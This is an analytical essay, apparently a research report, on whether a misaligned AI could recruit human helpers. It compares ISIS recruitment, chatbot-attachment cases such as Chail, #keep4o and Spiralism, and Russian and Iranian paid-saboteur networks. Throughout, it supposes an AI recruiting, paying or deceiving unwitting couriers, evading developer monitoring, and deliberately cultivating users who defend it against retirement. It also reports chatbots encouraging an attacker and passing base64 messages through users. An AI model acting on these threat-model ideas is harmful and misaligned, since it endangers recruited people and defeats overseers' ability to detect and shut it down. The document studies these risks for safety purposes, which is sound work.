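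ISIS also deceived people, but usually about what life would be like rather than about who was recruiting them. Only three women in the 220 interviews credibly claimed they had left home without knowing where they were going, though many men and women had no idea how bad it would be. One Irish convert asked her online mentor about the brutality she was seeing, and he told her it was propaganda to keep people away and that his group was going out for pistachio ice cream. An AI could also hide who it was, and the ISIS interviews offer almost no evidence on that kind of deception because nearly everyone interviewed knew which organisation they were joining.

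The recruits' stated motives may also be unreliable. Speckhard and Ellenberg (2020) describe their 220 interviewees as a convenience sample of people the researchers could reach, though they consider the results consistent with other studies. Speckhard conducted most of the interviews in prisons in Iraq and north-eastern Syria. She warned prisoners not to reveal new crimes and told them she hoped to use footage of anyone willing to denounce ISIS. Prisoners who hoped to go home had a reason to say they had come to help Syrian civilians. The problem may be worse in a study by the Beirut firm Quantum Communications. According to Fortune (2015), the study examined interviews with fighters shown on Saudi and Iraqi television. Both countries were fighting ISIS at the time.

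Even an honest answer may be incomplete. A need for belonging was one of the motives Speckhard and Ellenberg coded, and it was not in the top three for any group. Yet 46% of the foreign men named friends as an influence on their decision, and 56% of the foreign women named their husbands. A man whose friends have all left for Syria may sincerely say that he went to help the Syrian people, but he can't know whether he would have gone alone.

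### Recruitment without meeting anyone

Speckhard and Ellenberg, in *Is Internet Recruitment Enough to Seduce a Vulnerable Individual Into Terrorism?*, argue from 236 of the interviews that friends and husbands don't have to be in the same room to recruit someone, which would make them easier for an AI to imitate. In that set, 35 men and eight women, about 18%, said they had travelled to join after being recruited entirely online. In the later set of 261, the share was 31% among foreign men and 22% among foreign women, but only one local man was recruited entirely online.

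Recruitment described as "entirely online" still includes messages from a recruiter, or from friends and relatives who had already joined. A Pakistani man who worked in the petroleum industry said his recruiter talked to him for at least two months, telling him that ISIS needed engineers, promising him a post away from the fighting and saying it would be a great sin not to come. A 46-year-old Canadian woman, a survivor of sexual assault, had married an ISIS member online. He promised to restore her honour, told her she would be loved in Syria and threatened to divorce her if she stayed away. "It was not propaganda that worked on us," she said, adding that many of the women hadn't seen the videos.

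In the best available data on attackers, hardly anyone radicalised through propaganda alone. Hamid and Ariza's *Offline Versus Online Radicalisation*, published by the Global Network on Extremism and Technology (GNET), classified 439 jihadist attackers. It found that 54% had radicalised mostly offline, through friends, relatives or recruiters in places such as mosques and prisons. Another 18% had radicalised mostly online and had been in contact with like-minded people or a recruiter. Only eight people, or 2%, had been exposed to online propaganda without any known social contact. The remaining quarter had radicalised in both settings or left too little evidence to tell.

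The 2% may be too low, because Hamid and Ariza used that category only when the authorities had publicly described a case in those terms. Some of the cases with too little evidence could also belong there. But those who had contact with others online outnumbered those who had none by nearly ten to one. This is consistent with the interviews, in which online recruitment could succeed without a meeting but usually involved contact with another person. An AI that holds a conversation has more in common with the Pakistani man's recruiter than with a propaganda video, so the 2% is a poor guide to its chances of recruiting people. Cases of chatbot attachment are better evidence on whether people can come to trust and depend on a chatbot as they did on such recruiters.

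The online share also varies by movement and year. *The Use of Social Media by United States Extremists* covers 479 people from 2005 to 2016, drawn from *Profiles of Individual Radicalization in the United States*, a database of American extremists. Social media was the primary route for 19% of the Islamists and 2% of the far-right extremists. Among the Islamists, the share reached 45% in 2016. Social media counted as the primary route only if at least half of a person's socialising within the movement took place there, so people who only watched videos would not normally qualify.

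Face-to-face contact still had advantages. Hamid and Ariza report that 45% of Belgium's foreign fighters came from Brussels, which has 17% of the population, and most of those came from a few neighbourhoods. Internet access can't explain such clusters, because it was spread much more evenly. American University's *Face-to-Face Propaganda Is Most Effective to Influence Public Sympathy to ISIS* (2021) describes a study comparing types of propaganda, in which in-person exposure was significantly associated with sympathy for ISIS. The article treats this as proof that in-person messages work, but self-selection could also explain it.

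Online contact also made people easier to catch. About 12% of Hamid and Ariza's mostly online group completed an attack, compared with 29% of the mostly offline group, and police caught several who had unknowingly asked an informant or undercover agent for help. In the American data, 40 people who wanted to fight abroad had connected with an online travel facilitator, or someone they took for one, and only 12 of them reached a conflict zone, compared with 36 of the 76 who had not. An AI recruiting through messages would face the same danger from undercover officers, and its recruits would have as much reason to wonder who was writing to them.

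### Belief in an afterlife

Some of the pressure on recruits was religious. The Pakistani man's recruiter used the fear of sin to recruit an engineer rather than a suicide bomber, so beliefs about the next life could matter even for ordinary jobs. An AI could repeat those arguments to someone who already held the beliefs, but whether they persuade may depend on a community whose religious authority the believer accepts.

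Ginges, Hansen and Norenzayan (2009), in *Religion and Support for Suicide Attacks*, tried to separate private devotion from group commitment. In two surveys of Palestinians, people who attended religious services more often were more likely to support suicide attacks, but how often they prayed made no difference. An experiment with Israeli settlers, which used *priming* (bringing an idea to mind before asking a question), found the same pattern. In a survey of six religions in six countries, regular attendance predicted a combination of willingness to die for one's god or beliefs and hostility towards other groups, while regular prayer did not. In the researchers' interpretation, attendance strengthens commitment to a group.

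If they are right, community matters more than individual faith, and an AI that could offer only religious arguments would lack the more important of the two. But critics replied in 2010 that the method was a flawed test of religious belief. How often someone prays doesn't measure whether they think a martyr goes to paradise. If nearly everyone in a community believes in paradise, the belief can't explain why only some of them support attacks, even if none of them would without it. The surveys also measured support for attacks, not willingness to carry one out.

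Personnel records measure behaviour more directly. Among foreign fighters in one set of ISIS records, most of whom joined between 2012 and 2014, 11.4% volunteered for a suicide role. In records from ISIS's predecessor in Iraq in 2006 and 2007, the share was 56%. Both organisations could promise paradise to martyrs, so the promise alone cannot explain the fivefold difference. One possible reason is that ISIS increasingly offered territory to live in and a state to build, which gave recruits other reasons to come. The 88.6% who did not volunteer for a suicide role may still have cared about the afterlife, since a man who chose to be an ordinary fighter might also have expected to die and be rewarded for it.

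### What an AI could replace

None of these offers was necessary for everyone who joined. Many local men took jobs, many foreigners wanted to help Syrians, and some women followed their husbands. Contact with another person came closest to being a common requirement, and even that could be entirely online. The evidence therefore doesn't show that an AI must offer a shared religion or identity before anyone will work for it.

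Pay seems most able to replace belief when the work is ordinary and the worker has few alternatives, as with some of the local men who guarded borders or did office work for ISIS. These interviews don't show whether any sum would have persuaded a foreigner to give up a career and family, or how much it would have taken. Records of paid operatives outside ideological movements are better evidence of what people will do for money alone. Shared beliefs and personal ties look much harder to replace when the sacrifice is as large as emigration or death, although it is unclear how much the prospect of an afterlife contributes separately.

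An AI might be able to recruit through existing personal ties rather than replace them. In Hamid and Ariza's data, 87% of the attackers who had radicalised friends plotted in groups, and half of the minors who radicalised offline were recruited by a family member. If an AI won over one committed person, that person could approach friends and relatives face to face. The AI would then need to persuade far fewer people directly, and the new recruits would be joining someone they already trusted.

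## Cases of people who formed bonds with chatbots

Many recruits to ISIS followed a friend, a husband or a recruiter they had come to trust. Some people already treat chatbots as friends or partners, so an AI could try to fill that role. These attachments are evidence about whether an AI can offer the identity, community and hope of an afterlife that extremist movements can. They are weaker evidence about what attached people would do if an AI asked, because few of the chatbots in these cases seem to have asked for much.

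### Jaswant Singh Chail

On Christmas morning in 2021, a police officer found 19-year-old Jaswant Singh Chail in the private grounds of Windsor Castle, wearing a metal mask and holding a loaded crossbow. Chail said he was there to kill the Queen. After hearing six days of psychiatric evidence, the judge who sentenced him set out the order of events in *Sentencing Remarks of Mr Justice Hilliard* (Hilliard, 2023).

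Chail wanted revenge for the 1919 Amritsar massacre, in which troops under British command shot hundreds of Indian civilians. He told a psychiatrist that he had formed the plan in early 2021. That spring he applied to join the Ministry of Defence Police, partly to get closer to the royal family, and on 9 November he bought the crossbow. On 2 December, 23 days before he entered the castle grounds, he joined Replika, an app for creating artificial companions. He called his companion Sarai. Varga (2026), in *The Counterterrorism Blind Spot*, estimates that they exchanged roughly 5,000 messages, or more than 200 a day.

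Some of the chatbot's replies encouraged Chail. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (Krook, 2026) quotes the reply "I'm impressed" when he said he was an assassin, and "That's very wise" when he said his purpose was to kill the Queen. Three days before the attack, he asked whether he could go after his target earlier than planned, and the chatbot reassured him. But it had also told him that his purpose was to live. On Christmas Eve, when he wrote that he would die the next day, it replied that it would never let that happen, and then agreed that they would be united in death. A recruiter with a goal would probably not have contradicted himself like this, and the replies look more like those of a program that went along with whatever Chail had just written.

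Chail told the police that he gave himself up because he remembered the companion's message about living, and Hilliard accepted this. The companion therefore helped to stop an attack it had encouraged.

Hilliard found that Chail was psychotic by the time of the attack and had become so in September 2021 at the earliest, but that he had the idea of killing the Queen before he became ill. He also had the idea before he used Replika. The sentencing remarks don't contain a finding that the chatbot's encouragement was part of the reason for the crime, although Krook writes that the judge found this. But one psychiatrist thought that Chail's loneliness and depression made him especially vulnerable to the chatbot's encouragement, and another thought its supportive replies might have strengthened his intentions. Krook also argues that a human who had sent the same messages would probably have been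 guilty as an accessory, because English law can treat even slight encouragement as enough. That could be right, but a conviction on those grounds wouldn't show that the crime depended on the encouragement.

The case shows that a chatbot can become part of someone's hope of an afterlife. Chail told one of his psychiatrists that being united with Sarai after death was "quite a big motivating factor", and the judge, Hilliard, gave weight to that belief. Replika had no doctrine or clergy, and Chail supplied most of the belief himself. He had heard voices since childhood, one of them female, and he thought that voice and the companion on his phone were the same woman. Hilliard called his belief that he was talking to an angel through the app a delusion. An AI could make the same promise to anyone, but it would probably appeal to very few people who weren't already ill.

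Chail expected the guards to kill him, and the court sentenced him to nine years in custody. He was willing to make the kind of sacrifice a committed recruit makes, but he had chosen his cause before he used the app.

### Attacks in 2025 and 2026

Varga's July 2026 article for the Global Network on Extremism and Technology covers five more recent attacks. He distinguishes using a chatbot as an instrument, for example to get information about explosives, from its effect as an environment, in which months of conversation may change what a person believes and intends.

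| Attack | Chatbot use that Varga reports | Role in his account |
|---|---|---|
| Vehicle bomb, Las Vegas | A US Army Special Forces soldier used ChatGPT beforehand | Planning tool |
| Bomb at a fertility clinic, Palm Springs | The bomber researched explosives and detonation | Planning tool |
| Knife attack on police, Tira, Israel | A 16-year-old asked about methods of attack | Planning tool |
| School stabbing, Pirkkala, Finland | A 16-year-old used ChatGPT during months of preparation | Planning tool over a long period |
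| School shooting, Tumbler Ridge, Canada | The shooter talked to ChatGPT for months | Relationship, according to lawsuits |

Varga doesn't describe any of the five as acting on a chatbot's behalf. Four reportedly used chatbots for practical purposes. Not all the details are settled. For example, he says the Finnish attacker used a chatbot for six months, but in an earlier HSToday article, *The Counterterrorism Threat Blind Spot*, he said four.

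The evidence for a relationship comes mainly from Tumbler Ridge, where the shooter killed eight people in February 2026. Lawsuits against OpenAI allege that GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT at the time, used its memory of earlier conversations to build a profile of her, tracked her grievances and expressed empathy. One complaint calls it a "trusted confidante, collaborator and ally." HSToday treats these claims as unproven. OpenAI has confirmed that it banned the shooter's account in June 2025 and has said that it would now refer such an account to the police. According to the complaints, several employees recommended contacting the Canadian police at the time, but the company's leaders decided against it. She opened a second account and continued.

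Varga argues more broadly that chatbots weaken one of the restraints on people with radical opinions. Few of them act on those opinions, partly because friends and relatives object, but chatbots tend to agree with their users, which researchers call *sycophancy*. Research has shown that training can produce sycophancy, but its effect on violence is Varga's own inference. He also has a commercial interest, since his company developed a system for monitoring chatbot conversations. Even if he is right, a chatbot that agrees with everyone strengthens whatever aims its users already have. An AI recruiting for its own purposes would have to change those aims, which is harder, or find people whose aims already suited it.

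His point about secrecy bears more directly on recruitment. Private conversations with a chatbot give relatives, teachers and police nothing to notice, so an AI might be reported less often than a human recruiter who approaches people in a mosque or on a forum. But the developer usually has a record of what its chatbot wrote. At Tumbler Ridge, automated systems flagged the conversations and a safety team reportedly read them more than seven months before the shooting. A misaligned AI on a company's own servers would have to avoid that kind of check, or rely on the company only closing an account.

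### The protest over GPT-4o

A much larger and almost entirely peaceful case also involved GPT-4o, which OpenAI had made the default model in ChatGPT in May 2024. On 7 August 2025, OpenAI replaced it with GPT-5 and removed access for most users. People protested under the hashtag #keep4o, and within days OpenAI restored the model for paying customers. It permanently retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026.

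Lai (2026), in *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, analysed 1,482 English posts from the first nine days of the protest. About 27% expressed attachment to the model as a companion, and 13% described dependence on it for work. One user had named the chatbot Rui and wrote that without GPT-4o "he's not Rui." Others said they were grieving for a friend and wished they could have said goodbye. The posts came from only 381 accounts, so the percentages describe a small and vocal group, and people may exaggerate their grief in public.

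*The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026), a later study, covers much more of the protest. Wu collected 61,846 posts from 6,270 accounts between August 2025 and March 2026, defined a set of categories, and used GPT-4o mini, a smaller relative of the model in dispute, to sort the posts into them. Among the 22,879 posts that gave a reason for keeping GPT-4o, 37% mentioned trust or a continuing relationship, 31% its style or the quality of its answers, and 29% users' rights. A post could count under two reasons.

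*Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) interprets the protest as grief from attachment rather than a rational judgment about lost capability. Both studies suggest that grief was part of it. But a novelist who has spent a year learning to work with one model has a practical reason to object when it disappears, and customers can reasonably complain when a company withdraws something they pay for. Many of the protesters may have been acting for themselves rather than for the AI.

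The protesters also formed a community. In 11% of the posts that Wu could classify, the main subject was collective action, such as circulating petitions. Lai found that posts describing the change as forced on users demanded rights more often (16 of 31) than posts that used milder language or none (15%). Thirty-one posts are too few to establish a pattern, but the difference fits a familiar one, in which private complaints turn into a joint campaign once people have a common opponent. A company's decision and a hashtag were enough to start this campaign without GPT-4o organising it.

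*Empathy Is Not What Changed* cites a researcher's warning that a model tuned to respond to people's emotions can lead them to oppose its retirement. If so, an AI could gain defenders against being shut down without planning to, and a misaligned one could cultivate them deliberately. The warning is plausible, but the protest also shows that such a defence can fail. Posting peaked around the final retirement in February 2026, and OpenAI went ahead anyway. Most participants gave up some time and perhaps suffered some embarrassment, which is far less than ISIS recruits accepted.

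Loyalty to one model may not help another AI. Lai found few posts from people planning to move their companion elsewhere, and suggests that users saw the companion's identity as inseparable from GPT-4o and ChatGPT. Only 2% of the posts in Wu's study were mainly about alternatives. But when the companion app Soulmate closed, some users tried to recreate their companions on other services, according to research Lai describes. An AI that persuaded people it was their old companion, restored, might inherit their trust.

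### Spiralism

Some GPT-4o users began working to spread characters that the model had produced. For *The Rise of Parasitic AI*, Lopez (2025) read through hundreds and possibly thousands of accounts, mostly on Reddit, and described a pattern that took off in April 2025. A user would announce that a chatbot had "awakened", introduce its character on forums about AI sentience, and soon post little except text that the chatbot had written. Many of these users then set up forums or websites to promote *Spiralism*, a loose quasi-religion about spirals, self-awareness and unity among AIs.

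Spiralism offered several things that an AI supposedly lacks. Users had other believers to talk to, their own vocabulary and symbols, and a role, often with the title "Flamebearer". They circulated "seeds", prompts meant to bring out a similar character in someone else's chatbot. Lopez tried a few, and about half produced roughly the right kind of character. Users also made "spores", files that preserve a particular character so that it can reappear later or on another model. Spores offer the chatbot, not the user, a kind of survival after deletion. An AI could similarly promise to preserve a copy of the user's personality after death, but it is unknown whether many people would accept much risk for such a promise.

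Of these cases, Spiralism comes closest to people working for an AI. Lopez argues that the chatbot characters persuaded users to serve the characters' interests, which included creating more such characters, and compares the characters to parasites. Lopez also reports that most of these users did not seem like people who would otherwise have started such projects. This is better evidence of influence than the Chail case offers, because Chail had his plan before he started talking to Sarai.

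One reader objected in a comment that the users' behaviour needed no such explanation. If they believed the chatbots were conscious beings in distress, then posting on their behalf was misguided charity. The reader compared Lopez's approach to describing Christians as hosts of a self-replicating text without mentioning that they believe it is true. Lopez agreed that many acted from altruism or curiosity, but thought the chatbots had also given them an inflated sense of their own importance. The two explanations are compatible, and in both, the belief that an AI needs help is enough to make some people help it without pay.

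It is less clear that the chatbots had a common aim. Many users arrived at the same themes, apparently without copying one another, which suggests that the model tended to produce them. But the seeds also spread those themes, so later cases may be copies of earlier ones. Lopez found a few characters that opposed Spiralism, and thought these characters were mirroring their users. Lopez's best guess was that the characters mostly spread without a deliberate plan. A later post, *Persona Parasitology*, says that the comparison with parasites has mainly been descriptive, and asks what it would predict.

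In one exchange, the users seem to have helped the chatbots unknowingly. They were passing messages between two chatbots when the text switched to base64, an encoding that most people cannot read unaided. Lopez assumed that they no longer knew what they were copying and pasting. The decoded messages included commitments to non-violence, but the users could have passed on something harmful just as easily, in a few seconds.

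Users also gave many hours to these projects, dropped earlier interests and kept posting after moderators removed their work. Lopez writes that the effects ranged from preventing suicide to causing it. These users fall somewhere between a limited-task helper and a committed recruit, because they adopted the cause but mostly risked only their time and reputation. Their commitment was also fragile. Some gave up after the chatbot made a claim that was too obviously false, and activity fell noticeably in August 2025, probably because OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o.

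The strongest predictors Lopez noticed were heavy cannabis or psychedelic use, mental illness and an interest in mysticism, but this was an impression from reading accounts, and Lopez did not compare these people with other users. People with no history of mental illness can also become seriously involved with a chatbot. *What spy recruitment theory tells us about the risk of conversational AI* (Kremidas-Courtney, 2026) cites a scientific review that includes one such person, who spent more than 300 hours talking to a chatbot.

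### Cases without a denominator

These cases can't be used to calculate a yield. Lopez searched for people who were promoting chatbot characters, and Varga selected attackers who had used chatbots. Neither counted the people who had similar conversations and did nothing unusual. Without that comparison group, which lists of extremist recruits also lack, we can't tell whether chatbots make violence more likely.

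The #keep4o protest is the easiest of the cases to turn into a rate. Lopez cites 190 million daily ChatGPT users in 2025. Dividing that by the 6,270 accounts in Wu's study gives about one account for every 30,000 users. This is close to the one in 36,000 adult US Muslims whom police arrested in 2015 for supporting ISIS, although posting a hashtag is far easier than committing a crime. The similarity is a coincidence that depends on the choice of denominators. Most of the 190 million had no attachment to GPT-4o, and many had never used X, where the posts appeared. The 6,270 accounts also leave out people who cared about the model but protested elsewhere or only in private. Even with a good count of attached users, the rate would measure how many protested when a company took something away, not how many would do what an AI asked.

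The usual reply is that the rate hardly matters when the audience is so large. Kremidas-Courtney contrasts intelligence officers, who can recruit agents only through one slow relationship at a time, with chatbots, which hold hundreds of millions of conversations at once. If one in a million of those 190 million daily users would help an AI, it would have 190 helpers, and at one in 100,000 it would have 1,900. These shares are invented, but the reply is strong for any plan that needs only a few dozen ordinary helpers, because the share would have to be extremely small for the AI to find none.

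The reply works less well when a plan needs many helpers at once, or particular people. Users attached to chatbots are spread across characters with different personalities and aims, so one AI could direct them all only if it controlled or could coordinate those characters. It would also have to find the few willing users without alarming the rest.

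## Records of paid and deceived operatives

Some governments already run operations that resemble a plan needing only a few dozen ordinary helpers. According to Western and Israeli officials, handlers working for Russia and Iran have spent the past few years hiring strangers online to photograph buildings, spray graffiti, carry parcels and start fires. The handlers usually pay these people by the job and rarely require them to share a cause, so most are limited-task helpers, and some are unwitting. Extremist records mostly leave out helpers of this kind. Almost all of the evidence about them comes from police and security services, which know far more about the people who accepted than about those who refused.

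### Sabotage in Europe

European governments expelled hundreds of Russian intelligence officers after the full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, and Russia turned to hired outsiders. Cole (2026), in *Russian sabotage & cyber attacks hit all time high*, reports an estimate by the risk firm Dragonfly that Russian officers carried out 64% of Russia-linked incidents in Europe before 2022 and less than 10% since 2024, while the total number of incidents multiplied. *A new era of Russian sabotage*, by intelligence researchers at KCSI, attributes the change to the expulsions and better communications technology, and calls the result a "gig economy" of sabotage.

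Recruitment grew even though the expulsions left fewer officers to meet people in person, which suggests that messages from abroad can replace much of that contact. But the invasion also gave Russia a stronger reason to attack, so the comparison can't show how much of the growth came from the new method.

Counts of the incidents vary by source. The Associated Press (AP) includes an incident only when Western officials link it to Russia, its proxies or Belarus (*Russia is trying to overwhelm Europe with its sabotage campaign*). AP's count was 59 in March 2025 (*Western officials say Russia is behind a campaign of sabotage across Europe*) and more than 150 by May 2026 (AP, 2026). The Kremlin's spokesman told AP that Russia has no connection with the campaign.

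ICCT's *More of the Same. Russia's Crime-Terror Nexus* (2026) has the most useful data on the people involved. It updates a dataset that the counter-terrorism institute keeps with the think tank GLOBSEC, and covers 151 incidents between February 2022 and February 2026 and 172 perpetrators. About 95% of the perpetrators were ordinary citizens with no formal link to Russian intelligence, and 26% had a criminal record. According to DW, an earlier study from the same project drew a comparison with ISIS, which also recruited former criminals.

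ICCT found that money was the most important motive and that payment motivated all but one of the 172. But it also classes 26 of them, or 15%, as "believers" who acted out of pro-Kremlin conviction, so their motives must have been mixed. Believers often received several thousand euros, while most people who travelled to another country for a job received a few hundred. ICCT attributes the difference to believers' willingness to carry out more sophisticated attacks. If so, conviction made some people available for harder work but did not make them cheaper to hire. An AI with money and no cause could probably fill most of the jobs in this dataset, but it might struggle to fill the most demanding ones. Some believers had also approached Russian intelligence themselves, as some ISIS supporters had approached recruiters.

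Personal ties also mattered. About 90% of the perpetrators acted with at least one other person, and friends often brought in the younger ones. Prewar acquaintances who now worked for Russian military intelligence contacted many Ukrainian refugees from occupied territory. An AI would have no such acquaintances, so part of this record is a poor guide to what it could do, except where its helpers brought in their own friends.

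### Ukraine and Israel

Ukraine's security service, the SBU, has counted far more recruits than anyone else in Europe. According to the Ukrainian news site InternetUA (2026), the SBU says that Russian services drew 365 Ukrainian minors into sabotage and terrorism from 2024 to 2026, or 26.4% of everyone they recruited. That implies about 1,380 recruits. The prosecutor general's office, which counts from the start of the full-scale invasion, has charged only 45 minors, of whom 23 have been convicted and 22 are on trial. The reason the SBU's count of minors is eight times as high is not clear from the published figures. It may include children too young to prosecute, since criminal liability in Ukraine starts at 14 for some crimes and later for others, or minors whom the SBU identified but who were never charged.

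In the ICCT data, 11 of the 172 perpetrators (6%) were under 18. The share of minors in Ukraine was four times as high, though the same government recruited both groups by similar means. Some of that difference may come from how the two sources define a recruit, but the mix of helpers still seems to differ between countries, as ISIS's recruitment rate did.

Counts from Israel are smaller and fairly consistent. IBTimes UK's *At Least 60 Israelis Have Now Been Charged With Spying for Iran* cites a CNN investigation that found at least 60 indictments since 2023. The Insider, a Russian outlet, cites a count of 72 people identified between July 2024 and May 2026. New Lines Magazine's *Dozens of Israelis Were Recruited via Telegram to Spy for Iran* (2026) summarises reporting by the newspaper Haaretz on at least 70 people in jail. Nearly everyone in the Haaretz investigation was poor or marginalised,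 and none seemed motivated by ideology. The Shin Bet, Israel's domestic security service, reported that most Jewish Israelis who spied for Iran in 2025 did it for money, according to The Jerusalem Post.

These records are mostly accusations. Shalev (2026), writing in Hebrew for the Israeli news site Mako, found that courts had imposed some long sentences but had not yet decided the vast majority of cases.

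Twenty-four of the 72 people in The Insider's report, or 33%, were Russian-speaking immigrants or their children, a group that makes up about 15% of Israel's population. Members of this group were therefore about 2.8 times as likely as other Israelis to appear in the list. An Israeli editor quoted in the report blames low wages and a weak sense of belonging. Handlers also wrote to these people in job-search groups, stressed their own Russian origins and promised evacuation to Russia, so the group may have received more offers rather than accepted a larger share of them.

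### What the money bought

Handlers typically started with small, low-paid tasks and raised the pay and the danger over time. The sums in the table come from reports by ICCT, The Insider and IBTimes UK and from an indictment described by The Jerusalem Post. Several of the Israeli entries are allegations.

| Payment or offer | Task | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| $50 | Propaganda graffiti in Israel | The man did it, took fright and broke off contact |
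| A few hundred euros | Sabotage in another European country | Typical pay for people who travelled to do a job |
| About $1,000 | The location of a missile-defence battery | A reservist sent it, according to prosecutors |
| More than 76,900 shekels | Several tasks over about three months | The recipient says he was cheating the handler |
| About $33,000 | Killing the recruit's own commander | The recruit did not do it |
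| $100,000 | Killing an Israeli scientist | Police arrested the recruit after he collected a weapon |

People took photographs or painted slogans for very little money, and much larger sums did not lead to a killing. The Insider reports that no Israeli recruited online had killed or wounded anyone by the time of its article. According to the Russian-language Israeli site NEWSru.co.il, two Israeli air force technicians say their contact with an Iranian handler ended when they refused tasks involving weapons, and prosecutors say the two then tried to restart it for the money. The technicians' account suggests that some people will keep accepting harmless-looking jobs without moving on to violent ones, although defendants have a reason to say they refused violence.

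That limit doesn't hold everywhere. LB.ua (2026), a Ukrainian news site, reports that police suspect a 17-year-old girl of killing a soldier on Russia's orders. New Lines Magazine describes shootings at synagogues and Jewish schools in Canada and Europe by young people whom anonymous handlers had recruited online. *Iran's Israeli spy network* (Crissy, 2026) reports that Mordechai Maman, a 72-year-old Israeli accused of discussing assassinations during two visits to Iran, told his interrogators he didn't know what he would have done if Iran had brought him a million dollars.

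The cases can't show how many people go on from the first task to the worst one. Someone who took one photograph for $20 and stopped replying may never be noticed, while a person who burned down a warehouse probably will be, so lists of arrested people make escalation look more common than it is.

### People who did not know

Handlers also lied, sometimes about who they were and sometimes about the job itself. Jauns.lv's *Kas ir cilvēki, kuri izpilda Maskavas pasūtījumus?* describes two arson attacks in Estonia in January 2025. A Moldovan man working for Russian military intelligence set fire to a shop as a test and then to a restaurant called Slava Ukraina. He brought his cousin to the second fire. The cousin knew he was committing arson, but investigators concluded that he did not know about the Russian connection. The court sentenced the organiser to six and a half years and the cousin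 to two and a half, of which he had to serve six months.

Other helpers were deceived about what they were doing or whom they were working for. LB.ua, relaying the Financial Times, describes two groups of 15- and 16-year-olds near Kharkiv who photographed Ukrainian air defences for what their handlers called a "quest". According to the SBU, Russia used the information for later strikes on the city. The Ukrainian channel 24 Kanal (2026) reported in October that Russian agents had pretended to be the SBU and blackmailed teenagers into burning a logistics company's lorries. These teenagers might have refused if they had known they were helping Russia.

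Haaretz concluded that most of the Israeli detainees believed they had answered genuine job offers and still did not suspect otherwise after several missions. That belief is plausible for early tasks, such as one detainee's assignment to buy and photograph a packet of cigarettes. But ignorance is also the obvious defence, and the main defendant in the indictment described by The Jerusalem Post admitted that he knew he was dealing with an Iranian. Nobody has published a reliable estimate of the share of helpers who were unwitting.

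The best-known case is the killing of Kim Jong-nam, the estranged half-brother of North Korea's leader. In February 2017, two women wiped the nerve agent VX on his face at Kuala Lumpur airport, and he died soon afterwards. Siti Aisyah, from Indonesia, and Doan Thi Huong, from Vietnam, both said men had hired them to play pranks for a show and that they had played similar pranks before. Aisyah told Indonesian diplomats that her fee was 400 ringgit, about $90. Malaysian prosecutors charged both women with murder, which then carried a mandatory death sentence. In 2019 they withdrew the charge against Aisyah, and Huong pleaded guilty to a lesser offence and went free within weeks. Four North Korean suspects left Malaysia on the day of the killing.

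No court decided whether the women were telling the truth. If they were, someone persuaded them to handle a lethal poison and risk execution for about a day's pay, without appealing to a cause, threatening them or promising them paradise. The Israeli reservist who was offered $33,000 to kill his commander knew what he was being asked to do and didn't do it.

Couriers have been in similar danger. In October 2022 a lorry bomb on the Crimean Bridge killed its driver, who apparently did not know what he was carrying. Vasyl Maliuk, then head of the SBU, said in 2023 that his service had organised the attack and used people who did not know they were taking part. In March 2025 a bomb killed a 17-year-old and badly injured a 15-year-old who were carrying it through the Ukrainian city of Ivano-Frankivsk. The SBU said that the boys had made the bomb for money and that their Russian handlers had set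 it off remotely. The boys did not know that their handlers meant to kill them.

Deception weakens the argument that an AI could not send people to their deaths because it has no afterlife to offer. ISIS had to find men who would accept death for its cause, and most of its foreign fighters did not volunteer for suicide roles. A deceiver only has to find someone who will accept a delivery job, which far more people do every day. The number of people an AI could deceive this way would depend mainly on how many jobs it could make look harmless, whether anyone checked them, and whether delivery firms and workers learned to recognise the pattern. Deception also suits only some tasks. An unwitting courier can't decide what to do if the address is wrong, and will probably call the police if they find something strange in the bag.

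### Money, ideology, coercion and ego

Intelligence officers have long used the acronym MICE for the reasons people agree to spy: money, ideology, coercion (or compromise) and ego. Money includes relief from debt, ideology includes anger at one's own side, coercion includes blackmail, and ego includes resentment and the wish to matter.

All four motives appear in these records. Money is the most common, and ideology motivated the 26 believers in ICCT's data. Ukrainian prosecutors say minors took part mainly because of pay, blackmail and threats. The SBU says handlers exploit teenagers' wish for company and recognition, and that teenagers who have family conflicts or have been bullied are especially vulnerable.

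Critics of the scheme say it is too crude. Randy Burkett argued in the CIA's journal *Studies in Intelligence* in 2013 that agents' motives are mixed and change over time, and that officers would do better to use psychologist Robert Cialdini's six principles of influence: reciprocation, authority, scarcity, commitment, liking and social proof. Kremidas-Courtney writes that CIA training moved to these principles in 2013. If that claim is based on Burkett's article, it is too strong, because the article proposes the change but does not show what the CIA went on to teach.

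The sabotage records support the criticism about changing motives. Handlers make recruits film their completed tasks and can later use the footage for blackmail, according to Ukraine's Foreign Intelligence Service, as reported in UA.News' *Russia is recruiting Ukrainian refugees to carry out sabotage operations*. Someone who joined for money may continue out of fear, and a researcher who asks only about the first motive will miss the second. Cialdini's principle of commitment, the tendency to act consistently with what one has already done, would also help explain why small tasks come before large ones. But blackmail and rising pay could produce the same pattern, and these records can't separate the three explanations.

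Both lists describe why someone agrees to a request, so they do not cover people who were deceived about what they were agreeing to, as the women in Kuala Lumpur say they were. The lists also cannot be used to predict how many people will agree. If 90% of arrested helpers were motivated by money, we would still not know whether one in ten or one in 10,000 people would take the money.

### Arrests, cheating and limited access

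Hired strangers often cheat. The Insider describes an Israeli soldier who painted propaganda graffiti, photographed it for his handler and in some cases painted over it almost at once. He also sold false or publicly available information as secrets. In the case described by The Jerusalem Post, the second defendant admitted forging a document for the handler and, according to the indictment, used AI to make two files about supposed American and Israeli plans to attack Iran. An AI that could not inspect the results itself would also have to pay for evidence that someone could fake.

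Recruits who cheat their handlers can still be useful to them. The soldier who sold false secrets also sent a 48-second video of the control screens of Iron Dome, Israel's missile-defence system. The two air force technicians, including the defendant who said he was only cheating the handler, are accused of passing on material about fighter jets. These cases don't fit Haaretz's finding that none of the detainees had access to classified information. But most recruits seem to have had access to little more than a passer-by with a phone could have supplied. This matters most for a plan that needs one of a few authorised people, because cheap offers to strangers reach such people only by luck.

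Poland's internal security service reports that Russia is moving from individual recruits to "professional" networks, according to AP. Russia may be doing so because amateurs were unreliable or too easy to catch. Professionals would also be more capable but more expensive, and an AI that needed dependable helpers might face the same tradeoff.

These datasets include only people who were identified, so the share of helpers who get caught is unknown. German authorities recorded 320 suspected sabotage attempts in 2025 and rarely identified the perpetrators, while ICCT attributes 15 incidents in Germany to Russia over four years. If a tenth of the 320 were Russian operations, that one year had about twice as many as ICCT confirmed in four. ICCT found 29 of its 41 newly added incidents by looking back at earlier periods, often because investigators had only just published their findings.

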